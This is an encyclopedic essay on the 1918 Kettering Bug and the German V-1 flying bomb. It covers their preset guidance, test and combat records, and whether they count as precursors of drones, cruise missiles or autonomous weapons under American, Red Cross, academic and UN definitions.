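# The Kettering Bug and the V-1 flying bomb as precursors of autonomous weapons

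## How the Kettering Bug and the V-1 flew

The Kettering Bug was a small pilotless biplane that engineers in Dayton, Ohio, built for the US Army in 1918. It was designed to carry a bomb on a one-way flight but was never used in combat. The V-1 was a jet-powered German flying bomb, and Germany launched more than 20,000 of them at England and Belgium from June 1944. Both used preset guidance, meaning that people set the direction, height and distance before launch, and nothing on board searched for a target. They come up in debates about autonomous weapons because no human controlled them after launch. Smithsonian Magazine's *Unmanned Drones Have Been Around Since World War I* presents the Bug as an early drone. Gruen (1998), in *Preemptive Defense*, a US Air Force history, calls the V-1 the ancestor of the cruise missile, and Evans and Delaney (2018), in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London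 (1944–1945)*, describe it as "autonomous". The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Whether either machine comes close to meeting this definition depends on what its mechanism did between launch and impact.

### The Bug

The Army took the idea from the Navy. In April 1915 the inventor Peter Cooper Hewitt approached Elmer Sperry, whose company made gyroscopes, with a proposal for a "flying bomb", and the two men built automatic controls for aircraft. Werrell (1985) describes the tests that followed in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. The controls worked well in seaplanes with a safety pilot aboard and badly in aircraft without one. On 6 March 1918 a pilotless machine flew 1,000 yards as planned, the only success in 12 attempts. That October the Navy launched a pilotless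 seaplane with its distance gear set to 14,000 yards. The gear failed, and observers last saw the aircraft flying straight and level out over the ocean. A naval officer who watched an early trial in 1916 had already identified a deeper weakness, that such a weapon could hit a city, but only "at random within the limits of the city or fortress".

George Squier, the Army's Chief Signal Officer, saw a Navy demonstration in November 1917 and wanted his own version. He gave the job to Charles Kettering, the inventor of the automobile self-starter. *Twenty-Five Years Ahead of Its Time* (Taint, 2018), a history drawn largely from the Army's project logs, records the specification Kettering gave his team on Christmas Eve: 200 pounds of explosive, a range of 50 miles and a price of $575 apiece. The resulting machine was twelve and a half feet long, weighed 530 pounds loaded, and had a wooden frame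 covered with pasteboard, muslin and paper.

The crew launched the Bug from a four-wheeled dolly that ran along a portable track until the aircraft lifted off. It then flew on autopilot, a mechanism that senses an aircraft's heading, attitude or height and moves the controls to correct errors. A gyroscope provided a fixed reference, because its fast-spinning wheel holds its direction while the airframe turns around it. An aneroid barometer, a sealed capsule that swells as air pressure falls with height, detected height changes of a few feet. Kettering first tried to link these instruments to the controls electrically, then switched to air pressure. Suction from the engine's crankcase worked bellows that moved the control surfaces. The bellows came from a firm that made player pianos. The Bug had no ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. Orville Wright, who advised on the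 airframe, had the wings tilted upward by ten degrees so that the aircraft would right itself.

Accounts disagree about how the Bug measured distance. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo "Bug"* describes a control that closed an electrical circuit after a set time, stopping the engine. Smithsonian Magazine and Mailes, in *Science at War*, an article from an Air Force history office, instead describe a counter of engine revolutions. Mailes cites a 1930 memorandum by Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had watched the Dayton trials as a young officer. Werrell, who worked from the project's own papers of 1918 and 1919, describes a small impeller that turned in the airstream and drove a standard National Cash Register counter. After a set number of turns, the counter cut the ignition and folded the wings. Parsch (2005), in *Dayton Wright/Kettering Liberty Eagle ("Bug")*,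 also describes an air impeller, but lists Werrell among the sources and so adds little independent support. Werrell's account still has the best evidence behind it. The other two versions may describe an earlier design, or may be mistakes that later writers copied.

The Kettering Bug's accuracy depended on how it measured distance. A timer gives the right distance only if the aircraft keeps to its expected speed, so a weak engine brings the bomb down short. A revolution counter is accurate only if each turn of the propeller carries the aircraft equally far, which is untrue in a climb. An air impeller measures the distance flown through the air directly, so a slow aircraft just takes longer to reach the count. In all three versions, the engine then stops, the wings come away, and the fuselage falls with its 180 pounds of explosive.

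### The trials of 1918 and 1919

The Bug took most of September 1918 to get off the ground. On 14 September it flew about a hundred feet and crashed nose-first. On 2 October it flew for nine seconds, veering so wildly that the Army observers scattered.

The best-remembered flight took place two days later. The Bug was set to fly straight and level at 1,000 feet, but after launch it reared up, almost looped, climbed to roughly 10,000 feet and circled there for some 20 minutes before the watchers lost sight of it to the east. It came down near Xenia, about 25 miles from the launch point and 1,000 feet from a farmhouse. Werrell puts the whole flight at 45 minutes, with more than 60 miles of circling. Heading control and height control had both failed, and according to Taint the flight ended only because the engine ran out of fuel. Farmers were still searching for a pilot when the officers drove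 up. One officer pointed to Hap Arnold, who was wearing a flying jacket, and told the crowd that Arnold was the pilot and was unhurt.

On 22 October a Bug finally flew as planned. It took off, held a straight course and crashed at its set distance of 520 yards. The Army judged the flight "perfectly successful".

The Armistice stopped work at Dayton, but the Army went on testing. One of four launches succeeded at Amityville, on Long Island, and four of fourteen at Carlstrom Field, in Florida, in the autumn of 1919. Adding two successes in six attempts at Dayton, Werrell counts 7 in 24. That count is too high, because it seems to include the runaway that crashed at Xenia. Werrell calls the hop of 22 October "another" success, which implies an earlier one. The best of the Florida flights covered 16 miles before the engine gave trouble, and the other three successes there covered about two miles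 or less. No Bug ever flew a straight course of anything like 50 miles, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been at the range Kettering designed it for.

Sources also differ on how many Bugs were built. Mailes gives 45 finished aircraft at the Armistice, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says "fewer than 50". Werrell and Taint, who both used the Army's project report, give 20. Werrell also lists five airframes and eleven partly built Bugs. Some of the higher figures may include these, or may count Bugs ordered rather than built.

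The project had cost about $275,000 by March 1920. That month the Air Service decided to put the automatic controls into full-sized aircraft, so that a pilot could take over when they failed, and this ended development of the Bug. Its successors later ran out of money, and the Army stopped the last work on bomb-carrying aerial torpedoes, as such aircraft were then called, in May 1932. In his report on the Florida tests, James Doolittle, then a lieutenant, had concluded that the ideal aerial torpedo "must be radio controlled".

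### The V-1

German engineers had also expected to need radio, because they thought a flight from Germany to England was too long for a preset course. The conquest of France in 1940 shortened the distance and, according to Werrell, removed the need. In June 1942 the German air force gave top priority to a cheap flying bomb with an engine by Argus, an airframe by Fieseler and guidance by Askania. The first powered flight, on Christmas Eve that year, covered 1,000 yards. By the following July a V-1 had flown 152 miles and come down half a mile from its target.

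The V-1 used a pulsejet engine, which is little more than a tube with a grid of shutter valves at the front. Air enters through the valves, fuel burns, and the pressure shuts the valves, so the hot gas can escape only to the rear. This leaves a partial vacuum, which opens the valves again. The V-1's engine repeated this cycle nearly fifty times a second, producing the buzz that Londoners learned to listen for. The engine could not run below about 150 mph, so a catapult threw the bomb up a ramp some 180 feet long and released it at around 200 mph. German crews also launched V-1s from bombers over the sea.

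The V-1 held its heading with a gyroscope and a magnetic compass. The gyroscope commanded the rudder and responded at once to any swing of the nose, but it drifted slowly over a long flight. The compass did not drift, so it was used to keep correcting the gyroscope back to the set bearing, though its needle swung too much to steer by from moment to moment. A clock could also put the bomb into a turn soon after launch, so the ramp did not have to point straight at London. *The Flying Bomb* (U.S. Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1944), which describes the mechanism from wreckage recovered in England, gives the limit of this turn as one minute, or about 40 degrees. Two more gyroscopes measured how fast the aircraft was turning and pitching, and compressed air from bottles in the fuselage moved the rudder and elevators.

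A barometric capsule again controlled the bomb's height. Crews could set it for any altitude up to 10,000 feet, though most bombs crossed the English coast at 2,000 to 3,000 feet.

The V-1 measured distance with an air log, a propeller about ten centimetres long on the nose, geared to a counter. The crew set the counter before launch, and it counted down in flight. After about 38 miles it armed the warhead. At zero it fired two small detonators in the tail, which locked the rudder and elevators and pushed out spoilers that tipped the bomb into a dive. The engine usually cut out at this point, and the sudden silence gave people below a few seconds' warning. The Navy's analysts thought the cut-out was deliberate, but Werrell explains it as a side effect of the steep dive, which interrupted the flow of fuel.

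### Performance and numbers

The standard V-1 had a range of about 150 miles (240 km) and carried 848 kg of explosive. Evans and Delaney give an average speed of 555 km/h (345 mph), but the bomb sped up as it burned fuel, crossing the coast at roughly 340 mph and reaching London at closer to 400 mph. This change in speed would have made a timer an inaccurate guide to distance, whereas an air log measures the distance flown through the air directly. A late version with a wooden wing and a smaller warhead could fly 220 miles.

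The V-1 was far less accurate than the wartime press reported. Time's *How the Robomb Works* gave its maximum error as a few thousand yards. Using British records of where the bombs fell, Evans and Delaney found that only half landed within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, the presumed aiming point. The average point of impact for bombs from the French ramps was 5.6 km south of the bridge. These figures overstate the V-1's accuracy because they leave out bombs that never reached the London area. The results of German trials between August and November 1944 included every launch. Of 258 bombs, fewer than a third came down within 30 km of the aiming point at a range of 225 km, or within 15 km at a range of 100 km. Premature crashes caused at least 35 percent of the failures.

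London was big enough to make up for much of this inaccuracy. The wartime civil defence region covered 1,869 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of more than 24 km. A bomb that missed Tower Bridge by 12 km still fell among houses.

Published launch totals differ mainly because they cover different things. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the British official history, breaks down the attack on England as follows.

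| Period | Launched from | Launched | Destroyed by defences | Reached London region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 15 July 1944 | 4,271 from ramps in France, 90 from aircraft | 4,361 | 1,241 | 1,270 |
| 16 July – 5 September 1944 | 4,346 from ramps in France, 310 from aircraft | 4,656 | 2,222 | 1,070 |
| 16 September 1944 – 14 January 1945 | Aircraft only | 1,200 | 403 | 66 |
| 3 – 29 March 1945 | Ramps in the Netherlands | 275 | 91 | 13 |
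| Whole campaign | 8,892 from ramps, 1,600 from aircraft | 10,492 | 3,957 | 2,419 |

Most of the aircraft-launched figures are estimates, so small disagreements are expected. Evans and Delaney count 10,386 launches for the same months. The RAF Museum's *Fieseler Fi 103 V-1 Flying Bomb* gives "nearly 9,000", which matches the ramp launches alone. None of these totals includes Belgium, where the port of Antwerp was the main target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *V-1 Launches, June 1944-March 1945* (2020) lists 11,988 launches against Belgium, more than against England, and its figures for the two countries total about 22,500.

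The V-1 flew straight and level and could not dodge anti-aircraft fire because it had no means of detecting it. The table also shows that 29 percent of the bombs launched in the first five weeks reached London. That share fell to 23 percent after the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast and used better radar and shells that burst when they came near a target.

### Sensing a flight and sensing a target

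Both machines could measure and correct their own errors in heading and height without human involvement. When a gust pushed the V-1's nose to the left, the gyroscope kept its direction, and the rudder moved until the nose lined up with it again. The barometric capsule and the elevators corrected height in the same way. The Bug used a cruder form of this arrangement and made the same kinds of corrections when it worked.

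The V-1 measured only its own flight. A description on the history blog ww2data (2019) lists its control units as three gyroscopes, a capsule for height, a clock, a compass, the air log and the diving mechanism. None of these responds to anything on the ground. A homing weapon also has a sensor that detects the target itself, for instance by its sound or radar echo, and the weapon steers towards it. If a crew had set the counter wrongly, a V-1 meant for London would have dived into the Channel or a field in Essex.

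Distance was an even weaker case than heading and height, because the autopilot corrected those two throughout the flight, whereas the air log only counted the distance flown through the air. If a bomb flies at airspeed *v* against a head wind *w* for a time *T*, the log records *vT*, but the bomb covers only (*v* − *w*)*T* over the ground. The crew can allow for this by including the forecast wind in the calculation before launch. If the real head wind exceeds the forecast by *e*, the bomb still falls short by *eT*.

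In round numbers, a V-1 covering 200 km at 600 km/h is in the air for 20 minutes, so a wind forecast that is wrong by 20 km/h moves the point of impact by about 6.7 km. A Bug covering 80 km at 80 km/h is in the air for an hour, so the same mistake moves its impact by 20 km. The Bug's error is three times as large over less than half the distance because the error grows with time in the air. However, 80 km/h is slow for the Bug. At the 185 km/h that Parsch gives, the flight would take 26 minutes and the error would shrink to about 8.6 km. An unexpected cross wind causes the same kind of error sideways, because the compass keeps the nose on the right bearing while the air carries the aircraft to one side.

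Neither machine could detect that the wind was blowing it off course. A steady wind carries an aircraft along as a river carries a swimmer, so air still meets the nose at the same speed and from the same direction as on a calm day. The log turns at its usual rate, the compass and gyroscope show the set heading, and the capsule registers the set pressure. Every instrument reads correctly even though the aircraft is heading for the wrong place. To correct the error, the machine would have needed a way to compare its position with the ground, such as by sighting a landmark or taking a radio fix, and a way to pass the correction to the controls. The Bug had neither. Some V-1s carried a radio transmitter so that ground stations could plot their course, but the stations could not use it to send corrections back.

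Developers of preset aircraft between the wars ran into the same limit. By early 1922, Mailes records, the American team doubted that an aircraft could hold a predetermined course without equipment to correct it in flight, and the Army turned towards radio. In Britain, the RAF tested a faster machine, the Larynx, over the sea and then over the Iraqi desert between 1927 and 1929. One landed five miles from its target after flying 112 miles. The RAF concluded that accuracy depended mainly on weather information, and that beyond 100 miles a preset aircraft was useful only against targets the size of a city or an industrial district.

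## Three accounts of what the two weapons led to

Historians and journalists disagree about where the Bug and the V-1 belong in the history of weapons. Some begin the history of drones and robotic weapons with them, because they flew with no one aboard or steering them. Others class them as early cruise missiles. Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a 2018 book about autonomous weapons, begins the history of "smart" weapons with a German torpedo that steered towards the sound of ships.

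These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because writers use "precursor" in several senses. It can mean that an old weapon resembles a later one, which anyone can check by comparing the two. It can mean that the old weapon is a technical ancestor, which requires evidence that drawings, parts or engineers moved from one project to the next. It can also mean that the old weapon influenced the people who planned later ones, which requires evidence of what those people knew and wanted.

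### Drones and robots

The British mostly called the V-1 the buzz bomb or the doodlebug, after its noise. Americans often called it a robot. On 1 July 1944, less than three weeks after the first V-1s reached England, the *Army and Navy Journal* ran an item headed "U.S. Invented Robot Planes", about American patent applications for aerial torpedoes in 1918 and 1919. *Time* used the name "robomb". *The JB-2 and the Dawn of the Sled Track* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024) quotes General Bennet Myers as saying in November 1944 that the Army Air Forces might never need "the robot bomb", since they did "not go in for indiscriminate bombing attacks".

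The names show how novel a pilotless bomber seemed in 1944, but they aren't evidence that anyone thought the V-1 chose its targets. Newspapers had been calling ordinary autopilots "robot pilots" since the 1930s, and "robot" meant only that the machine flew itself.

Rogers (2018), in *The Idea of Drone Warfare Is Older Than You May Think*, gives a better reason for tracing drones back to the Bug. He calls drones "merely the latest technological incarnation of a long-held ambition" to win wars quickly and with few American deaths. The First World War killed or injured 200,000 Americans, and American air strategists never wanted to fight that way again. Colonel Edgar Gorrell proposed bombing the enemy's arms factories so that American troops would face an army short of ammunition. Rogers presents the Bug as an early attempt to build the technology for such a war, and the armed drone as a recent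 one. By his count, the United States carried out 57 drone strikes under George W. Bush and 542 under Barack Obama, who had promised to end the country's ground wars.

This argument requires only that the same wish recurred, not that any part or drawing passed from the Bug to the Predator. Others shared the vision of war without crews. Hall (2021), in *Book review*, quotes a 1921 warning by the inventor Nikola Tesla, taken from H. R. Everett's history of early unmanned systems, that armies and navies would one day travel under the sea and through the air "with not a man onboard". C4ISRNET (2019), a defence news site, calls the Bug and the Navy's Sperry flying bomb the "spiritual grandfathers of the Tomahawk and the Reaper", and "spiritual" accurately describes a link that rests on a shared wish.

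But Rogers's chronology is weak. He places the change in American strategy in the years just after the war and names the Bug as one of its products, but Kettering's team built the Bug in 1917 and 1918. He also writes of "huge investments" in new technology, although the Bug's budget was modest. And because he discusses only American ambitions and never mentions the V-1, he gives no reason to count a German weapon among the drone's ancestors.

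A larger difficulty is that a Predator or a Reaper has a pilot. Scharre, who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon, explains that the US Air Force dislikes the word "unmanned" for this reason and prefers "remotely piloted aircraft". Keeping one aircraft over an area around the clock takes seven to ten pilots and about twenty more people to operate its sensors. Like the V-1, these aircraft carry no one, but their crews can change course, hold fire and bring them home, while a V-1 crew could not control the bomb after it left the ramp.

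The public historian Matthew McIntosh places the Bug and the V-1 in the history of robotic weapons in general, whatever their relation to the Reaper, and calls them "the first true steps toward automated warfare". But if that history starts with weapons that steer themselves without a crew, it starts with naval torpedoes, some decades before the Bug. Torpedoes already kept their own depth in the nineteenth century, and from the 1890s they carried gyroscopes to hold a straight course. The engineers who called their aircraft "aerial torpedoes" were acknowledging this precedent.

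### Cruise missiles

The Bug and the V-1 both fit the definition of a cruise missile, a pilotless aircraft that flies to its target on wings and an engine and destroys itself there. In *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, Werrell treats "cruise missile" and "aerial torpedo" as names for the same weapon, writing of "the cruise missile, or the aerial torpedo, as it was then called". His history runs from the Sperry and Kettering machines through the V-1 and its American copy to the missiles of the Cold War. His introduction shows that people have made the same large claims for the weapon throughout its history. Admirers compared the aerial torpedo to the invention of gunpowder before the First World War ended, and in 1977 a journalist ranked the cruise missile behind only gunpowder and the atomic bomb.

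Later writers also trace the idea to the aerial torpedo, including Goebel (2024) in *Early US Cruise Missiles*. Veres (2018), in *The Complete History of U.S. Cruise Missiles*, reviews Bill Yenne's book of the same name, which covers missiles from the Sperry flying bomb to the Tomahawk. The book's subtitle misdates Kettering's Bug to the 1920s. Not all sources agree on which American weapon came first. Quigg (2014), in *JB-2*, calls the American copy of the V-1 "America's first cruise missile", which is reasonable if the first cruise missile has to be reliable enough for quantity production.

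The American copy of the V-1 is the best evidence of technical descent in this history. In the summer of 1944, American engineers received V-1 wreckage from England and used it to build their own version, which the Army called the JB-2 and the Navy called the Loon. Myers thought it "a good one", but the war ended before anyone fired it at an enemy. In the late 1940s, the Navy launched Loons from submarines and added radio control. This experience helped it develop Regulus, a larger, nuclear-armed missile that submarines carried in the 1950s.

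The connection to the V-1 is much weaker after that. Goebel notes that none of the American cruise missiles of the 1950s saw combat and that the services had largely retired them by the end of the 1960s. Werrell titles his chapter on the next generation "US Cruise Missiles Revitalized", and its first heading is "Advancing Technology". The new missiles kept little of what was distinctive in the V-1. Designers had dropped the pulsejet, and they replaced the air log with far better navigation. Scharre describes how the land-attack Tomahawk stays on a planned route by comparing the ground below it with stored images, a comparison the V-1 could not make.

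Like the V-1, the JB-2 needed a push to reach flying speed, so the American military built tracks on which a sled could accelerate it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, the modern sled track, which engineers use for high-speed testing, exists chiefly because of the JB-2 programme.

The Bug has no comparable descendants, because the Army gave up first on it and then on its successors. No one has shown that the V-1 came from the Bug, and the German firms had their own engine, airframe and autopilot work to draw on. Both machines relied on a gyroscope and a barometer, but these were the obvious instruments for the job, and two teams could have chosen them independently. Werrell's sequence is sound as a history of one type of weapon, but reading it as evidence that the Bug led to the V-1 would be a mistake.

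### Weapons that sense a target

Scharre begins "the path to autonomous weapons" before either machine, with the Gatling gun of 1861, which loaded and fired itself as long as somebody turned a crank. The Maxim gun of 1883 used its recoil instead of a crank. Both guns fired wherever a person pointed them and could not detect their targets. For Scharre, the next step came when designers gave weapons sensors, which he calls "the initial stages of intelligence".

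His "first successful" precision-guided munition is the German G7e/T4 Falke, or Falcon, a torpedo that entered service in 1943. An ordinary torpedo ran straight and missed if the submarine's crew had misjudged the target's speed or course. The Falke ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on passive acoustic sensors, which picked up noise in the water without sending out a signal. When they detected a merchant ship, the torpedo turned towards the sound and exploded on reaching the ship. Only three U-boats used the Falke in combat before Germany replaced it with the G7es/T5 Zaunkönig, or Wren, whose faster motor let it catch warships as well.

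The Wren torpedo homed on propeller noise, whichever ship it came from. If it curved round after launch, the loudest vessel in range might be the submarine that had fired it. Scharre reports that Germany lost two U-boats this way, U-972 in December 1943 and U-377 in January 1944. He says that Germany then introduced a 400-metre safety run before the homing gear switched on, although his description of the earlier Falke already includes one. U-boat crews also learned to dive as soon as they had fired and then keep silent.

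The Allies exploited the same weakness. They towed a noisemaker called the Foxer behind their ships so that a Wren would chase it instead. But the Foxer was loud enough to give away a convoy's position to other U-boats, and Germany soon produced a Wren with a better seeker.

A change in the wind could bring a V-1 down in the wrong borough, but the V-1 did not identify targets, so it could not mistake one for another or be lured away by a decoy. Homing weapons introduced a new kind of failure, in which the mechanism works as designed but attacks something its users did not intend. This is a major concern for people who worry about autonomous weapons today, and it is the best reason for beginning the history of these weapons with the Falke homing torpedo.

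Scharre does not make this comparison himself. His chapter on the history of automated weapons mentions neither the Bug nor the V-1, and the book's index has no entry for either or for Kettering. He may have left them out because he was looking for precision, which neither machine had, so the omission doesn't show that they don't belong in that history. He does include the psychologist B. F. Skinner's wartime scheme to steer a bomb by having a pigeon peck at an image of the target. The pigeon bomb was never used in combat, but unlike the Bug and the V-1, it had a way of seeing where it was going.

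The claim that homing missiles descend from these torpedoes also needs care. The book's description on the library app Libby calls Wrens "antecedents of today's homing missiles". The resemblance is fair to point out, but showing descent would require evidence that later designers worked from the Wren, and Scharre offers none. He mentions that the United States had its own early homing weapon, the Bat, a glide bomb that found ships by radar. Weapons that sense their targets also have an older precedent. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, places homing missiles one step after the land mine, which also responds to its victim but cannot move.

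The lines are also less separate than they look in the family trees. In the 1980s the US Navy had two types of Tomahawk missile. One followed a planned route to a fixed target on land, which is roughly what the V-1's designers had wanted their bomb to do. The other flew out to sea, searched for the radar signals of Soviet ships and attacked a ship if it found one. This second type belongs to the history of both cruise missiles and homing weapons.

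### Influence, and the problem of hindsight

The Bug's strongest claim to be a precursor is its influence, mainly through Henry Arnold. Rogers calls the Bug Arnold's "brainchild", which is too generous, since Squier started the project. But Arnold had watched the trials, and he remembered the Bug as much better than it was. Rogers quotes his claim that it could come "within a hundred yards of its target after a 40-mile run", and comments that Arnold's claims about accuracy were "rarely lived up to". No Bug ever flew 40 miles on a straight course.

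Arnold's mistake hardly matters to the question of influence, since planners act on what they believe. By the time he led the Army's air arm, he had gone back to Kettering for another aerial torpedo, the GMA-1. The same two men were taking up an idea the Army had dropped, which is hard to explain without the Bug. The Bug's influence on the JB-2 is less clear. Arnold commanded the Army Air Forces when they copied the V-1 to make it, and his old enthusiasm may have made him quicker to approve the project. But hundreds of V-1s were falling on London in the summer of 1944, and an air force with no experience of the Bug would also have had good reason to study them.

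A general objection to all of these genealogies is that each writer began with the weapon of the day and searched the past for something like it, and such a search will nearly always succeed. Werrell dated his introduction June 1983, when the Pentagon planned to buy more than 10,000 cruise missiles for almost $30 billion, and his book treats the Bug as an early cruise missile. Rogers wrote in 2018, after hundreds of drone strikes, and treats the same machine as an early drone.

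Katherine Chandler, a scholar of drone warfare, has done the most to show what such searches miss. Her book *Unmanning* (2020) follows experimental pilotless planes that Americans flew between 1936 and 1992. According to Antipode Online's *Book Review Symposium* (2022), the book dwells on failures and contingencies and starts with planes used as targets for gunnery practice. An endorsement on Rutgers University Press's page for the book gives a strong version of her argument, that people had to efface a "wayward and failure-ridden history" before drones could take on their present role. A history that goes straight from the Bug to the Reaper similarly leaves out the crashes, the Army's two decisions to stop, and Doolittle's call for radio control.

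Chandler also distrusts the word "unmanned". In the abstract of her dissertation, *Drone Flight and Failure* (2014), she calls it an "apparent misnomer" that "dissociates technologies and humans". The V-1 supports her view, because although no one steered it in flight, a crew had decided before launch where the flight should end.

The objection can be partly answered. Hindsight affects which old machines a writer notices, but not whether American engineers built the JB-2 from the remains of V-1s or whether Arnold went back to Kettering. People could also see a likeness without drones or Tomahawks as examples, since the *Army and Navy Journal* linked the V-1 to the aerial torpedoes of 1918 while the attack on London was still going on. Its headline was a claim to American credit, not evidence of where the Germans got the idea. Chandler herself describes her dissertation as a study of "precursors"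 to today's combat drones, so she can hardly object to looking for them.

The drone account rests almost entirely on resemblance, the kind of evidence most easily distorted by hindsight. The cruise missile account is better supported, at least for the V-1 and its successors up to Regulus. The Bug's place in that account is less secure, because it failed most of its tests, the Army gave up the project twice, and its link to later missiles depends partly on one general's fond memory of it.

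## Whether a weapon on a preset course is autonomous

The V-1 can be a precursor of autonomous weapons even if it was not autonomous itself. Evans and Delaney call it "autonomous", which fits the everyday sense of the word, since it could fly 150 miles with nobody steering it. The word has a narrower meaning in arms control, though governments and scholars disagree about how narrow. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted. Most of the proposed definitions depend on who or what selects the target. The V-1 is hard to classify under them because it so often hit something that nobody had selected.

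### The American and Red Cross definitions

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues call this definition the most commonly cited. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text was still in force in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update.

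The V-1 meets most of this definition. A crew activated it by setting its instruments and launching it, after which no operator could intervene. It also engaged its target, in the sense that its air log started the final dive. But it did not "select" the target, because it sensed only its own flight. The 2012 version of the directive defined target selection as determining that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, is to be engaged. German officers did that before launch, when they chose a city as the target.

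The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which guide themselves to targets that people have chosen. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill that would put a nearly identical definition into law, describes weapons "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has already selected. The V-1 fits this category only if a whole city counts as a target, because its crew could aim it at London but not at the docks alone. It may also fall outside the directive altogether, because it was guided but could not select targets. According to the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the directive covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" but not unguided munitions.

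CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the American definition to include software that assigns targets to other weapons. Under that definition, classifying the bomb alone can mislead. If a program chose the cities and sent the settings to the V-1 launch ramps without human approval, the whole system would be autonomous, even though each bomb worked exactly as it did in 1944.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In its 2021 position, the ICRC explains that after a person launches the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike when it matches a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of ship. The V-1 does not fit this description because it held no target profile. Its air log was a sensor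 and the air it measured was part of the environment, but the count of propeller turns only tracked how far the bomb had flown.

The ICRC concluded that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". This was also true of every V-1 crew, so the V-1 produced the outcome that worried the ICRC even though it lacked the mechanism the ICRC had in mind.

### Freedom rather than intelligence

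Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, argues that a weapon's autonomy depends on its freedom to choose targets, not on its intelligence. A crude missile that chooses its own targets can therefore be more autonomous than a sophisticated one for which a person picks every target.

His main example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before attacking. The crew sends it to a search area, where it can fly for more than two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it detects. The American HARM missile also homes on radar signals, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a radar they already know about. Both weapons detect much the same thing, but the Harpy has far more time and space to find a radar its crew didn't know about.

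The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had the same kind of freedom, because crews would launch it towards a search area rather than at a particular ship. The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without using it in combat.

In Scharre's account, a weapon that follows a predetermined path to a predetermined target has very little autonomy, even if nobody can recall it. He does not discuss the V-1, but it is easy to infer that it belongs in this class. Whether people can recall a weapon after launch is separate from what the weapon itself can do, and a thrown stone cannot be recalled either. A V-1 might come down anywhere across many kilometres because the wind pushed it around, so this spread is not evidence of autonomy.

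### Broad and demanding definitions

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the approach that the Pentagon and the Red Cross share the "standard view". They think it is too broad for most purposes. It covers missile interceptors, landmines and anti-radiation missiles like the HARM, which Scharre treats as less than autonomous. Taken literally, it also covers combat dogs and the bats in an American wartime scheme to attach incendiaries to them, and it could even cover chatbots that pick out people online and send them propaganda. Even this broad definition leaves out the V-1, which flew a preset course and, unlike a bat looking for a roost, did not select where it would end up.

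The "demanding view" adds further conditions. British military doctrine of 2017 described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Neither the V-1 nor the Harpy meets this condition, so it does not help distinguish them. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive, since the strict wording let Britain declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. New doctrine replaced it with softer wording in 2022.

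In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard offered the most developed of the demanding definitions. They define an autonomous weapon as an "artificial agent" that can at least change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. They also require that people deploy it for the purpose of using physical force, and that it can "identify, select or attack the target" by itself.

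The V-1 comes closer to meeting this definition than the Pentagon's. Its counter ran down, armed the warhead and started the dive. These changes of internal state served a goal and needed no one's help. The V-1 was a bomb, so it also meets the condition about physical force. And because Taddeo and Blanchard wrote "or" where the Pentagon wrote "and", a weapon that only attacks seems to qualify. But the term "artificial agent" could exclude the V-1. Taddeo and Blanchard set out to separate automatic machines from autonomous ones, and they would probably class the V-1 as automatic.

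Lundgren and Wood have another reason for disliking the word "agent" in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition: they take agency to imply that something can bear responsibility for its choices, which would exclude every existing machine. They also object that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules in the field could never pass the legal tests for new weapons, so the definition settles the ethical debate in advance. Taddeo and Blanchard write only that a weapon "may also" have this ability, so the second objection overstates what they require.

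Lundgren and Wood's base definition stays close to the standard view. It covers machine-based weapons that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They added the condition about functioning so that a broken autonomous weapon would still count as one. The condition also helps avoid mistaking a malfunction for autonomy. The Kettering Bug that circled over Ohio and came down near Xenia was out of human control, but its own mechanism was not controlling it either, so its flight does not show that it could select targets.

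### The characterisation of September 2026

Diplomats have been working on the same problem under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) records that on 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted, by consensus, a report on three years of talks. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems as ones "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

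The three verbs are joined by "and", as they were in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December. The V-1 could do only the last of the three, so the wording excludes it. Lundgren and Wood still find the wording too broad, because a system built only to destroy equipment can also kill people, for example when debris lands on houses.

Before the group adopted the text, its Chair put on record several understandings of paragraph 25, which contains the characterisation. The Chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed to do. Whether the V-1 fits the characterisation therefore depends on what the bomb could do, not on what the Germans intended. The Chair's remarks are taken from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an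 official record and may contain errors.

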